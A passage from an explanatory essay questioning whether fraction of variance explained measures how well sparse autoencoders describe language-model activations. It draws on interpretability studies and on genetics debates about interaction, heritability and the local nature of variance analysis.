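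Dictionaries that leave similar amounts of variance unexplained can also differ in how much they harm the model's predictions. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. Some describe the running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, and others describe only what one component of a layer adds to that list. The unexplained variance was roughly comparable for both kinds, but the loss consistently rose more when the researchers replaced the running list with the dictionary's reconstruction. This makes sense because an error in the running list affects the results of all earlier layers, whereas an error in one component's output leaves the rest of the list intact.

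Improving the reconstruction can even make the predictions worse. *ScopeSAE* (2026) found that a model predicted text better from reconstructions than from its own activations. To find out why, the researchers split each reconstruction error into a part along the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation alters the loss fastest, and a part at right angles to it. Adding the right-angled part back to the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.33, even though it must have brought the reconstruction closer to the original activation and so raised the FVE.

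*DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar oddity in diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly filling in gaps instead of writing from left to right. Inserting an SAE at some layers lowered the loss. A lower loss isn't necessarily useful to someone trying to understand the model, because a model that predicts better is behaving somewhat differently from the original.

### Reconstruction errors compared with random ones

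In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Wes Gurnee (2024) tested whether a reconstruction does more damage than other points at the same distance from the original activation. For each activation in GPT-2 over 2 million tokens of text, Gurnee picked a random point as far away as the reconstruction, then ran the model with each of the two in place of the activation.

Gurnee measured the damage with the KL divergence, which compares all the model's next-token probabilities before and after the substitution and is zero if none of them changed. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so it can stay the same while all the other probabilities change. One commenter on the post doubted that a description needs to preserve all of these probabilities, because some of the differences may be noise that nobody wants to explain.

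The reconstructions changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. Gurnee ruled out several simple explanations:

- SAEs tend to produce reconstructions that are too short. But shortening the original activation by the same amount had almost no effect, and correcting the length of the reconstruction did not help.
- Errors on neighbouring tokens might reinforce one another. But when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, the reconstruction still did more than twice the damage on that token.
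- A few disastrous tokens might account for the average. But the whole distribution had shifted.

The gap varied a lot between individual tokens. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many did far more. The gap did not correlate with how common the token was. The gap was smaller for dictionaries of attention outputs (attention is the component that moves information between tokens), with a ratio of 0.9 to 1.7.

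Gurnee suggested that some features might be too dense or too nonlinear for an SAE to represent, and that the random points might be an unfair comparison. GPT-2's activations have 768 numbers, and a random direction in that space is nearly at right angles to any direction that the later layers respond to. A random error of length 1 typically changes the activation's component along such a direction by about 1/√768, or 0.036, while an error that points along the direction changes it by 1. If the later layers ignore small changes, most random errors will have little effect.

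One commenter took this as tentative evidence for SAEs, since errors would be unusually damaging if the dictionary contained directions that the model uses but their strengths were slightly wrong. Gurnee thought the argument was sensible but the explanation was more complicated, because the argument seemed to imply that every reconstruction should do unusual damage, and many did not.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the original result and then tried fairer comparisons. In one, they moved the original activation in the direction of the difference between two other randomly chosen activations, which keeps the error within the range of directions in which activations really differ. In another, they used differences between artificial activations drawn with the same spread and correlations as real ones. With either method, most of the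 gap disappeared. At layer 6, the SAE errors and the new random errors had nearly the same effect, though the agreement varied considerably between layers.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, reached a compatible result with a different method. They moved an activation step by step towards a target and recorded the step at which the model's output changed fastest. On average, this was step 41.1 when the target was another real activation, 41.5 when it was the SAE's reconstruction of that activation, and 52.5 when it was random.

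The word "pathological" therefore looks too strong. But Lee and Heimersheim's result gives little reason to ignore the unexplained variance. It suggests that the missing part affects the output about as much as an ordinary difference of the same size between two activations. The missing part would have to matter much less than that to be negligible.

### What the missing variance consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark separate linear from nonlinear error, then divide the linear part into features that a larger dictionary would learn and errors it would still make.

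Linear functions are useful here because they can detect directions missing from a dictionary. If a dictionary lacks a direction altogether, its error contains the activation's whole component along that direction, which is a linear function of the activation. If a feature instead switches on at the wrong threshold, the error jumps, and a linear function can't fit the jump.

The researchers collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and used 150,000 of them to find the linear function that best predicts the SAE's error. On the rest, this function explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the errors, depending on the dictionary. They defined the nonlinear error as the part of the activation left unexplained after adding the predicted error to the SAE's reconstruction. The predicted errors mostly did not point along the activation. The researchers checked this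 because some SAEs make every reconstruction too short, which a linear function could correct.

Nobody can observe the features a larger dictionary would have learned, so this part of the estimate comes from a trend. At the middle layers the researchers studied, with a fixed number of active features per token, only the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew. They fitted a curve to the total unexplained variance and extended it to dictionaries of unlimited size. They estimated the absent features as the drop from the current level to the level where the curve flattens out. That level is above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain even with an unlimited dictionary.

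If the trend continues, larger dictionaries will fix only the part of the error due to absent features. The trend is weaker at some other layers, where the nonlinear error also shrank somewhat as dictionaries grew. Larger and smaller dictionaries reconstruct mostly the same tokens poorly. Choosing the feature strengths with a slower, more accurate search reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Allowing more active features per token reduces the nonlinear error but makes the description harder to read.

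The nonlinear error can't be dismissed as noise that the model doesn't use. In one experiment, Gemma 2 9B ran on reconstructions with either the linear or the nonlinear error added back. Each part lowered the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps contributed slightly more than its share.

This still doesn't prove that the nonlinear error contains features the model uses. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* raises the possibility of "introduced error", which is distortion added by the SAE itself. Removing that distortion would improve the model's predictions, just as restoring a missing feature would, so the substitution test can't distinguish the two. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error found less interpretable features than one trained on the linear error and left more of the variance unexplained (59% versus 54%), which is consistent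 with the nonlinear error containing fewer undiscovered features. Part of the unexplained variance may therefore be distortion added by the SAE rather than features it missed.

### Simple features and complex ones

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which features matter equally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, avoided this problem by training small networks on tasks they had designed. One network received 32 binary inputs and was trained to compute two unrelated features, each with its own output. The easy feature was whether one particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The network learned to compute both perfectly, including for combinations of inputs that were not in its training data.

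*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at the last layer before the output, the answer to the easy question explained over 50% of the variance and the answer to the hard one about 5%. This is close to the two-number example. A description that left out the hard answer would cover about 91% of the variance tied to the two answers, but only half of what the network does.

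The researchers confirmed that the network uses both signals. They computed the average difference between activations with and without each feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Pushing along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answers to the hard question, and changed its answers to the easy one only when the push was extremely large. Pushing along the easy feature's direction reversed only the easy answers. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller push, so the output layer evidently weights the weaker signal more heavily. In this network, then, a larger share of the variance is not necessarily a larger share of what the model uses.

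When they kept only the two directions with the greatest variance, the network answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. Its answers to the hard question didn't improve until they kept at least four directions. An SAE doesn't select directions this way, but Lampinen and colleagues note that it is also trained on squared error, which favors capturing high-variance features first.

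They traced the imbalance to two main causes. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and whatever they learn first takes up more variance. There are also more ways to compute a complex feature, which spreads its variance over several patterns of activity. When they taught the network the hard feature first and counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs, the imbalance disappeared. A feature present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the network computed both perfectly.

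The bias isn't universal. One kind of image classifier used more variance to represent colour, the easiest feature to learn, but another kind used more for shape, the hardest. Some training methods also removed or slightly reversed the effect. Because the researchers made the features equally important, the experiments don't show how often a large language model relies heavily on a feature that accounts for little of the variance. They do show that a small share of the variance isn't evidence that a feature is unimportant.

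### A few enormous numbers

The massive activations described earlier are the opposite case, where one direction has nearly all the variance and carries little information about the text, though the model does use it. Delisle and Tan explain that early layers write these values to create attention sinks. The attention weights that a token gives to itself and earlier tokens must add up to 1, so when none of those tokens is relevant, much of the weight goes to one with a massive activation. Other researchers have found that removing just one of the network's weights that produce these values can severely damage a model. A description that reconstructs this direction has therefore captured an important mechanism, but that single mechanism can account for 97% of the score.

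Leaving out the first token of each text is an easy remedy in some models. Llama-3.1-8B has its massive activations mainly on that token, and leaving it out reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7% without it.

The problem also affects some published dictionaries more than others. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is typically only 2% to 5% higher than the overall figure. For Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice the overall figure. Vision models can have the same problem. In DINOv2, an SAE left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

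Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the dominant direction, train the SAE on the rest, and add the direction back before the model continues. This frees a lot of capacity, because a standard SAE with 64 active features uses about 63 of them on the dominant direction whenever a massive activation occurs. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the rise in loss fell from 0.115 to 0.065. The error outside the dominant direction fell by about a third, but that works out to a barely noticeable improvement in FVE, from roughly 0.9996 to 0.9998.

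They also tried rescaling the activations to spread the variance more evenly across directions. This reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39% but made the total error 2.4 times as large, so the dictionary did worse by the usual score.

### When variance is a reasonable guide

Much of the evidence above fits a weaker claim, that variance and effect are usually correlated. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary while keeping the number of active features fixed, and found a regular relationship between reconstruction error and the damage to GPT-2's predictions. The proportional effects of linear and nonlinear error in Gemma 2 also support this claim. Lampinen and colleagues mention a study by Fel and colleagues, which found that simpler features tended to matter more to the decisions of classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, though complex features still contributed.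 If that is typical, the features with the most variance often matter most.

The relationship weakens in broader comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries damaged the model's predictions less than other designs with the same reconstruction error. The relationship also broke down in some cases, such as when they changed the number of active features after training. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six dictionaries at one layer of Gemma 3 1B and tested predictions of how changing several features together would affect the model's behaviour. Across three behaviours, the correlations between unexplained variance and the errors in those predictions ranged from −0.11 to 0.03. A researcher can reasonably use FVE to choose between two dictionaries of the same design for the same layer, but a score of 0.9 doesn't show that a dictionary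 captures nine tenths of what the layer contributes.

Another response is to stop training SAEs to explain variance. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 to preserve the model's next-token probabilities, with a sparsity penalty but no reward for reconstructing the activation. With the same number of active features, these SAEs raised the loss less than 45% as much as conventional ones. In one comparison, a conventional SAE needed 69 active features per token to keep the rise in loss to 0.145, while the new kind needed 28. The conventional SAE must have used many of its features for variance that matters little to the predictions.

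The new SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse, both at the layer where the researchers inserted them and at every later layer. The later layers may be reaching the same predictions through a different computation, in which case the features describe something the original model doesn't do. So a small rise in loss doesn't show that a description is faithful either.

To reduce this risk, Braun and colleagues trained a third kind of SAE that also had to keep the activations at later layers close to their original values. It needed 37 active features for a rise of 0.125, and by the last layers its reconstruction errors were about as small as those of the conventional SAE. Training it took two to three and a half times as long.

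McDougall and colleagues used a cheaper compromise for some of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. They trained them on reconstruction in the usual way, then continued briefly with an objective that combines reconstruction error and the change in the model's output:

(MSE + αβ × KL) / (1 + β)

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. α rescales the KL term to the same size as the MSE term, so that β alone sets how much the output counts. If β is 0, the formula reduces to ordinary reconstruction. β has no standard value because the right balance depends on whether the researcher cares more about what the activation contains or about what the model does with it.

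## Interaction: when contributions cannot be added up

When researchers run a model on reconstructions, they remove the unexplained part of each activation and keep the explained part. Removing the unexplained part might do more or less damage if the explained part were also missing. The second premise of the argument from variance to understanding is that the damage would be the same.

Contributions cannot be added up when the effect of one part depends on the value of another. Geneticists call this interaction. They have argued since the 1930s about how much of it there is, partly because interaction in how genes work can be almost undetectable in the variance.

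### Hogben's letter to Fisher

In the 1930s, Lancelot Hogben, an experimental embryologist and statistician, argued in a letter to R. A. Fisher that if the heritability of a trait is x percent, it doesn't follow that the variance "would be reduced by x percent if there were no genetic difference". Fisher later replied that he saw the point, and that the analysis of variance "only considers additive effects". Lu and Bourrat quote the exchange.

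Tabery (2008), in *R.A. Fisher, Lancelot Hogben, and the Origin(s) of Genotype-Environment Interaction*, argues that Fisher and Hogben had different concepts of interaction. Fisher tried to divide the variation in a population between nature and nurture, and interaction complicated that division. Hogben wanted to know how genotype and environment work together as an organism develops. There can be little interaction in Fisher's sense where there is a great deal in Hogben's.

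Lu and Bourrat illustrate Hogben's point with a second field of plants. It has the same two genotypes and three temperatures as their first, again in equal numbers, but different heights:

| | e1 | e2 | e3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| g2 | 27 | 20 | 13 | 20 |
| Average | 16 | 15 | 14 | 15 |

Each row is a reaction norm, the list of heights that one genotype produces across the environments. In the first field the two reaction norms were parallel, with g2 always 10 units taller. Here they cross, since a g2 plant is 22 units taller than a g1 plant at e1, 10 units taller at e2 and 2 units shorter at e3.

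The total variance is 49.7. The genotype averages are still 10 and 20, so the genetic variance is still 25, and the usual formula gives a heritability of 25/49.7, or 0.503. The temperature averages are almost equal, so the environmental variance is only 0.7. The remaining 24 is interaction variance, the part left over when we predict each height by adding the average effects of its genotype and its temperature.

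If we make every plant g1, the heights become 5, 10 and 15, and the variance falls by 66%. If we make every plant g2, the heights become 27, 20 and 13, and the variance falls by 34%. The average of the two reductions is 50.3%, the same as the heritability, but Lu and Bourrat doubt that this average has much practical use. A farmer has to choose one genotype, and neither choice removes half the variance.

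The figure for temperature is more misleading. Temperature differences account for about 1% of the variance, but they strongly affect the height of each type of plant. If all the plants grew at e1, their heights would be 5 and 27, and the variance would rise to 121. At e3, the heights would be 15 and 13, and the variance would fall to 1. Temperature has a small share because moving from e1 to e3 makes g1 plants taller and g2 plants shorter, and the two effects nearly cancel in the average.

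A description of this field that records only genotype has an FVE of 0.50, one that records only temperature has an FVE of 0.01, and one that records both has an FVE of 1. Nearly half of the variance can be explained only by using both factors together.

### A rule that looks additive

In that field the interaction variance is large enough to serve as a warning. It can also be small when nothing in the mechanism is additive. Suppose a and b are switches that can each be +1 or −1, and the output is their product:

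y = a × b

Flipping either switch always reverses the output, but the direction of the change depends on the other switch. The next table shows the share of the variance in y that each switch explains on its own, for independent switches set to +1 with different frequencies.

| How often each is +1 | a alone | b alone | Additive total | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 50%, b 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
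| a 90%, b 50% | 0% | 64% | 64% | 36% |
| a 90%, b 90% | 39% | 39% | 78% | 22% |
| a 99%, b 99% | 49% | 49% | 98% | 2% |

In the second row, a is +1 nine times out of ten, so its average is 0.8. The best guess for y given only b is therefore 0.8 × b. These guesses have a variance of 0.64 and y has a variance of 1, so b alone explains 64% of the variance. Knowing only a doesn't help predict y, because b is equally likely to be positive or negative. So a alone explains none of the variance, even though flipping it would always reverse the output.

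If we write m for the average of a and n for the average of b, the general formulas are:

additive variance = n²(1 − m²) + m²(1 − n²)

interaction variance = (1 − m²)(1 − n²)

The interaction variance is the product of two quantities that both shrink towards zero as the switches become more lopsided, so it shrinks faster than the additive variance. In the last row, almost every case has both switches at +1 or just one of them at −1, and an additive rule can predict those cases well. Both switches are at −1 only once in 10,000 cases, where the best additive rule predicts about −2.9 and the true answer is +1. That rule explains 98% of the variance in y even though it is badly wrong on one of the four possible combinations.

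The rule connecting a and b to y is the same in every row. Only the frequencies differ, so neither a large additive share nor a small interaction share is evidence about the rule.

Networks learn functions of this kind. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the hard question was whether an odd number of four inputs were on, which amounts to multiplying four such switches. If each input is on half the time, independently of the others, even three of them together explain none of the variance in the answer.

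### Why most genetic variance is additive

Biologists know of many ways genes affect one another, yet most of the genetic variance they measure is additive. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) set out to explain why in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*. For 86 human traits in Australian twin studies, the average correlation was 0.58 between identical twins and 0.29 between fraternal twins. Additive genes would produce this two-to-one ratio if growing up together had no effect. Interactions lower the fraternal-twin correlation below half the identical-twin correlation, and a shared home raises it above half. The two effects could cancel out, but Hill and colleagues thought this unlikely on average across so many traits.

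Their explanation for the pattern is that most gene versions are either rare or very common. If a version is rare, nearly everyone carries either no copies of it or one. A straight line can pass through any two points, so a rule that adds a fixed amount per copy fits nearly everyone, whatever effect a second copy has.

One of their models is the product rule in genetic form. Two genes each have two versions, and an organism that is purebred for both has a trait value of either 0 or 2, depending on which versions go together. Every other organism has a value of 1. If both versions of each gene are equally common, none of the genetic variance is additive. If one version of each gene has a frequency of 0.3, 43% is additive, and at 0.1 it is 88%. With a realistic spread of frequencies in a population of 1,000, the expected additive share is 92%. But in a model where a hundred genes can all substitute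 for one another, almost none of the variance is additive, though Hill and colleagues argue that such extreme models don't fit the resemblance between relatives.

Hivert, Wray and Visscher (2021), in *Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS*, give a formula for where the interaction goes. When two genes interact in this way, the average effect of the first is

average effect = own effect + (2q − 1) × interaction effect

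where q is the frequency of one version of the second gene. If q is 0.5, the interaction drops out of the average effect. At any other frequency some of it counts as additive. Hivert and colleagues list it as a common misconception that estimating additive variance means assuming that genes don't interact.

Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits*, accept that additive variance is usually large but deny that we can infer from this how genes work. The standard method first fits a straight line relating the trait to the number of copies of a gene variant, and the variance this line explains is called additive. The other terms can explain only the remaining variance. Huang and Mackay reversed the order by first fitting dominance, a pattern in which one copy has the same effect as two.

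When a gene's two versions are equally common, the straight line still explains two thirds of the variance if one copy has the same effect as two. The dominance rule also explains two thirds if the effects are additive. In both cases, the wrong description scores high on data that the other describes perfectly.

Huang and Mackay then tried this on human height data. Even under the crude assumption that the rarer version of each gene is always recessive, the dominance rule explained a substantial part of the variance. So did a rule based on interactions between randomly chosen pairs of variants. Both estimates were higher than the additive one. The reasoning that people apply to additive variance would then imply that additive effects are unimportant for height, a conclusion Huang and Mackay consider as mistaken as the usual one.

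Crosses between two strains provide better evidence. Each version of a gene ends up in about half of the offspring, which Hivert and colleagues note maximises the variance due to interaction. Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*, studied 4,390 offspring of a laboratory yeast and a vineyard yeast. Across 20 growth traits, additive effects explained a median of 43% of the variance and interactions between pairs of genes explained 9%. They had favoured traits that seemed likely to involve interactions, so 9% may be too high for traits in general.

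This is much stronger evidence of additivity than the twin data, because a product rule doesn't look like a sum when frequencies are near one half. Even so, Bloom and colleagues warn that a small contribution to the variance doesn't mean that interactions are absent or unimportant for understanding a trait. They also found that two genes seldom interact when neither has a detectable effect by itself. Only 16 of the 205 interacting pairs from their full search were of this kind.

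In *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, Monnahan and Kelly (2015) studied 11 pairs of gene regions in the yellow monkeyflower, a wildflower. For each pair, they bred plants with all nine combinations of gene versions. They found many interactions, but most of the genetic variance was still likely to be additive. A region's average effect depended strongly on which versions of other regions were common in the population. Breeders could use the additive variance to predict the next generation, but the prediction would change as selection altered how common those versions were.

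### Interaction and missing heritability

Interaction can also distort estimates of how much remains to be found. By 2012, geneticists had linked over a thousand places in the human genome to common diseases and traits, but these explained less than half of the heritability of most traits. The gap became known as missing heritability, and most geneticists attributed it to undiscovered variants.

Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012), in *The mystery of missing heritability*, pointed out that the calculation divides two quantities from different sources:

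share explained = variance due to known variants / total additive variance

Researchers can calculate the heritability due to known variants from the variants themselves. They infer total heritability from how closely relatives resemble each other, using formulas that assume genes don't interact. If genes do interact, those formulas overestimate the total, and part of the gap between the two figures isn't due to missing variants. Zuk and colleagues call this part phantom heritability.

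In their model, a trait depends on several biological processes, each supplying something it needs, and the scarcest supply determines the trait. Genes have additive effects within each process, but improving one process does nothing if another is the bottleneck. In an example with four processes, the trait's correlation is 62.4% between identical twins and 35.4% between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives an apparent heritability of 54%, but the additive effects of all the genes account for only 25.4% of the trait's variance. Geneticists who found every relevant variant would think they had explained less than half of the heritability.

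For Crohn's disease, an inflammatory disease of the gut, the 71 places in the genome linked to it at the time explained 21.5% of the estimated heritability. If the disease depends on three such processes, interaction could account for 80% of the rest. Zuk and colleagues estimated that detecting those interactions directly might require a study of around 500,000 people.

Stringer, Derks and colleagues (2013) objected in *Assumptions and Properties of Limiting Pathway Models for Analysis of Epistasis* that the effect is large only under special conditions. For highly heritable traits, the model also requires a large influence from the shared home. The four-process example includes one, which is why its fraternal twins are more than half as similar as its identical twins despite the interactions. The model also assumes that the processes are uncorrelated and have the same average level. With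 two processes, a difference of one standard deviation between the averages roughly halves the phantom heritability, because the same process is then usually the bottleneck. Positive correlations between the processes also reduce the phantom heritability.

Recent genome data make a large phantom heritability less likely, at least on average. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the complete genomes of 347,630 people. Across 34 traits, the additive effects of the variants they measured captured about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. The figure was about 80% for height and 34% for the length of telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. For 15 traits, the two estimates did not differ significantly.

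Interaction is one possible explanation for the remaining 12%. Wainschtein and colleagues also mention extremely rare variants, large rearrangements of DNA, and stretches of the genome missing from their reference sequence. The 88% figure also doesn't directly test the twin formula that Zuk and colleagues criticised, because the newer estimates from relatives already adjust for non-additive effects. Those estimates may still be too high. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* points out that siblings share more of their surroundings than cousins do, so some environmental influence can be counted as heritability.

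Huang and Mackay's argument implies that an additive formula could account for 100% of the variance in height in a population with those gene frequencies even if the genes did not act additively. The formula would be enough to predict height in that population, but a biologist looking for the mechanism would need other evidence.

Interactions can inflate the denominator in estimates of explained heritability, but not in FVE, because researchers measure the variance of the activations directly. But anyone who treats all the unexplained variance as undiscovered features makes much the same assumption as the geneticists who attributed missing heritability to undiscovered variants. Nonlinear error persisted in larger dictionaries, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

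### Why effects don't add up in a network

What matters for the second premise is how the later layers use the sum of the reconstruction and its error. Let f(x) be some measure of the model's output when the activation is x, and let u and v be two parts of x. They could be two features, or one could be the whole reconstruction error. The effects of removing u and v add up to the effect of removing both only if

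f(x − u) + f(x − v) = f(x) + f(x − u − v)

If the later layers only multiplied by fixed weights and added, this would hold for any two parts. But a network like that could compute very little, so designers put nonlinear steps into every layer.

The simplest such step is a threshold. Many units in a network output nothing, or almost nothing, until their input is large enough. With suitable thresholds, a network can respond only when two features are both present, or respond fully to either one:

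| Features present | Response if both are needed | Response if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| u and v | 1 | 1 |
| only u | 0 | 1 |
| only v | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

If both features are needed, removing either one causes a drop of 1, and so does removing both. Adding the separate effects counts the same drop twice. If either feature is enough, removing one has no effect and removing both causes a drop of 1. A researcher who tested the features one at a time in the second case would conclude that neither matters.

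Each layer in Llama and Gemma models contains units that compute two numbers from the activation and multiply them. A description with a high FVE can fail to predict the product. In the earlier two-number example, suppose the first number is +3 or −3 and the second is +1 or −1, all equally often and independently. A description that gives the first number exactly and omits the second still has an FVE of 0.9. But if a later layer multiplies the two, the product is equally likely to be +3 or −3 whatever the first number is, so the description explains none of the product's variance.

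Even unrelated features interact through rescaling. Before using an activation, a layer typically divides it by a measure of its overall size. If an activation consists of two parts at right angles, with lengths 3 and 1, its total length is about 3.16, and dividing by that length shrinks the smaller part to 0.32. If the larger part is removed, the smaller one has length 1 after the division, so removing one feature roughly triples the other. Attention has a similar effect. Each token's attention weights must add up to 1, so removing whatever attracts attention to one token increases the weight on the rest.

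Whether effects add up also depends on how output is measured. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and two features each add 2 to the log odds of the right one. On that scale their effects are additive. The probability of the right word is 50% with neither feature, 88% with one and 98% with both. From 98%, removing one feature lowers the probability by 10 percentage points, and removing both lowers it by 48. Hivert and colleagues make the same point about disease, where effects that add on an underlying scale of risk needn't add when the outcome is whether someone falls ill.

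### Parts that step in for one another

Experiments on language models have found cases where either part is enough. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified a few attention heads, separate units within the attention component, that copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When they disabled those heads, the model still preferred the right name almost as strongly. Other heads, which had contributed much less before, took over the copying.

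Thomas McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a larger model in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. When they disabled one attention layer at a time while the model recalled facts, a later layer often compensated for part of the lost effect. This happened even though the model's developers had trained it without dropout, which would have been the most obvious explanation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which rewards backups.

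In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda tested several families of models on ordinary text and found that compensation was common but incomplete, and that it varied widely from one text to another. Some of it came from the final rescaling step, which enlarged what was left when a head's contribution disappeared. This could make up for as much as 30% of the head's direct effect. So a measured backup can be a side effect of rescaling rather than a separate mechanism that the model has learned.

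In all three studies, the effect of removing a part was smaller than the part's contribution while it was present. The researchers disabled heads and layers rather than dictionary features, so their figures don't apply to reconstruction error. The mechanisms should still apply, because later layers rescale and redirect attention regardless of what was removed.

In the comparison of six Gemma 3 dictionaries, unexplained variance was almost unrelated to errors in predicting the effects of joint changes. Interaction may also explain this result, because FVE measures how well a dictionary rebuilds the sum, while the later layers determine how the terms in that sum combine.

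### When adding is close enough

Additivity is often a good approximation for small changes. Suppose a layer multiplies two numbers that are currently 3 and 1. If both increase by 10%, the product rises by 0.63, from 3 to 3.63. Increasing each number alone raises the product by 0.3, so the separate effects add up to 0.6, which is only about 5% too low. But setting either number to zero lowers the product by 3, and so does setting both to zero, so adding the separate effects gives twice the right answer. In a smooth function, halving the size of two changes roughly halves their separate effects but cuts their interaction to about a quarter.

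This helps explain why adding back the linear or nonlinear part of the reconstruction error improved Gemma 2's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. The model was already running on a fairly good reconstruction, and each part was a modest correction. This proportionality may not hold for a description that leaves out half the activation, or for an experiment that deletes a feature entirely.

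Researchers can also make the effects additive by holding the nonlinear steps fixed. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic froze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values on one particular text, so that the direct contributions of earlier features to a later one added up exactly. However, the resulting account is specific to that text and omits how the model computed the attention weights.

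Otherwise, the only way to find out whether contributions add up is to measure. For two parts, this takes four runs of the model: with both, without the first, without the second, and without either. Testing every combination of features is impractical, since a token with 300 active features has 44,850 pairs. But researchers can test groups of features, and they can test the reconstruction and its error with only four runs, since these are just two parts.

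Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.1 without the error (the unexplained part), 6.5 without the reconstruction and 7.0 without either. Removing the error raises the loss by 0.1 if the reconstruction is present and by 0.5 if it is absent. The error therefore accounts for either 2.5% or 12.5% of the total rise of 4.0, depending on which part is removed first. Loss recovered uses the first figure. A large gap between the two figures would mean that much of the effect of the reconstruction and the error comes from their interaction, so the error has no single share of the effect for an FVE to estimate.

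## Dependence on the text the score is computed on

Every FVE is an average over some body of text, as the four losses in that test would be. The third premise of the argument from variance to understanding is that the share of variance explained would be about the same on other text. Lewontin argued that shares of variance don't carry over like this, even when the mechanism stays the same.

### The same plants at different temperatures

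Lewontin thought geneticists ought to study reaction norms instead of shares of variance. A share of variance depends partly on how many plants of each genotype there are and where they grow, but a g2 plant's height at a given temperature is the same whatever else the farmer has planted.

In the field where the reaction norms cross, g1 plants reach 5, 10 and 15 units at the three temperatures, and g2 plants reach 27, 20 and 13. Suppose the farmer uses only two of the temperatures, again with equal numbers of every combination:

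| Temperatures used | Genetic variance | Total variance | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 and e2 | 64 | 73.25 | 0.87 |
| e2 and e3 | 4 | 13.25 | 0.30 |
| e1, e2 and e3 | 25 | 49.7 | 0.50 |

The plants and their biology are the same in every row. At e1 and e2, g2 plants average 16 units taller, so genotype accounts for most of the variance. At e2 and e3, the average gap is only 4 units.

The share due to interaction changes too, from 12% at e1 and e2 to 68% at e2 and e3. A researcher who tested only e1 and e2 might conclude that genotype and temperature have nearly additive effects. Lewontin warned against this inference, because a restricted range of environments usually leads researchers to underestimate interaction.

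He called the analysis of variance "a local analysis", meaning that it describes one particular mix of genotypes and environments. A bigger sample doesn't change this. Measuring a million plants at e1 and e2 would give a very precise 0.87, which would still be wrong for the other two rows.

Growing every plant at e1 removes a source of variation but raises the total variance. Removing genetic differences can do the same. Suppose g1 plants are 20 units tall at all three temperatures, while g2 plants are 10, 20 and 30. Both genotypes average 20, so heritability is zero, and the total variance is 33.3. The variance doubles if the farmer plants only g2 and falls to zero if she plants only g1.

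Some reaction norms are nearly flat across the environments a species usually meets and steep outside them, a pattern called canalisation. A study under ordinary conditions would show little effect of either genes or environment, and would be a poor guide to unusual conditions.

Lewontin had little direct evidence of how often real reaction norms cross. His main example came from experiments that Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky published in 1944 on the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. They took copies of one chromosome from a wild population, bred flies with two identical copies, and measured how well the larvae survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature, probably because of a single harmful gene. Most did better at some temperatures than at others, and many of their reaction norms crossed. Wild flies rarely have two identical copies of a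 chromosome, so the data show that crossing happens but not how common it is in nature.

In *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, Taylor (2006) objects that such graphs make environments look too simple. Temperature varies along a single scale, but two farms can differ in many ways, and the differences that matter for one variety of plant may not matter for another. Bodies of text, like farms, differ in many ways. Chat logs and chemistry papers differ in vocabulary, format and subject, so we can't estimate a score for a third kind of text by placing it somewhere between them.

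### When a local answer is enough

Bourrat responds to the charge of locality by arguing that most other causal claims are local too. In his example, only one of four genotypes affects the risk of skin cancer, so heritability is zero in a population without that genotype and positive in a population that has it, and both figures are correct.

He also distinguishes two reasons why a result may not carry over to a new population. The population may contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, or the cause may work differently there because background conditions have changed. Someone who knows the effect of each genotype can calculate the new heritability if only the proportions differ, but has to measure again if the cause works differently.

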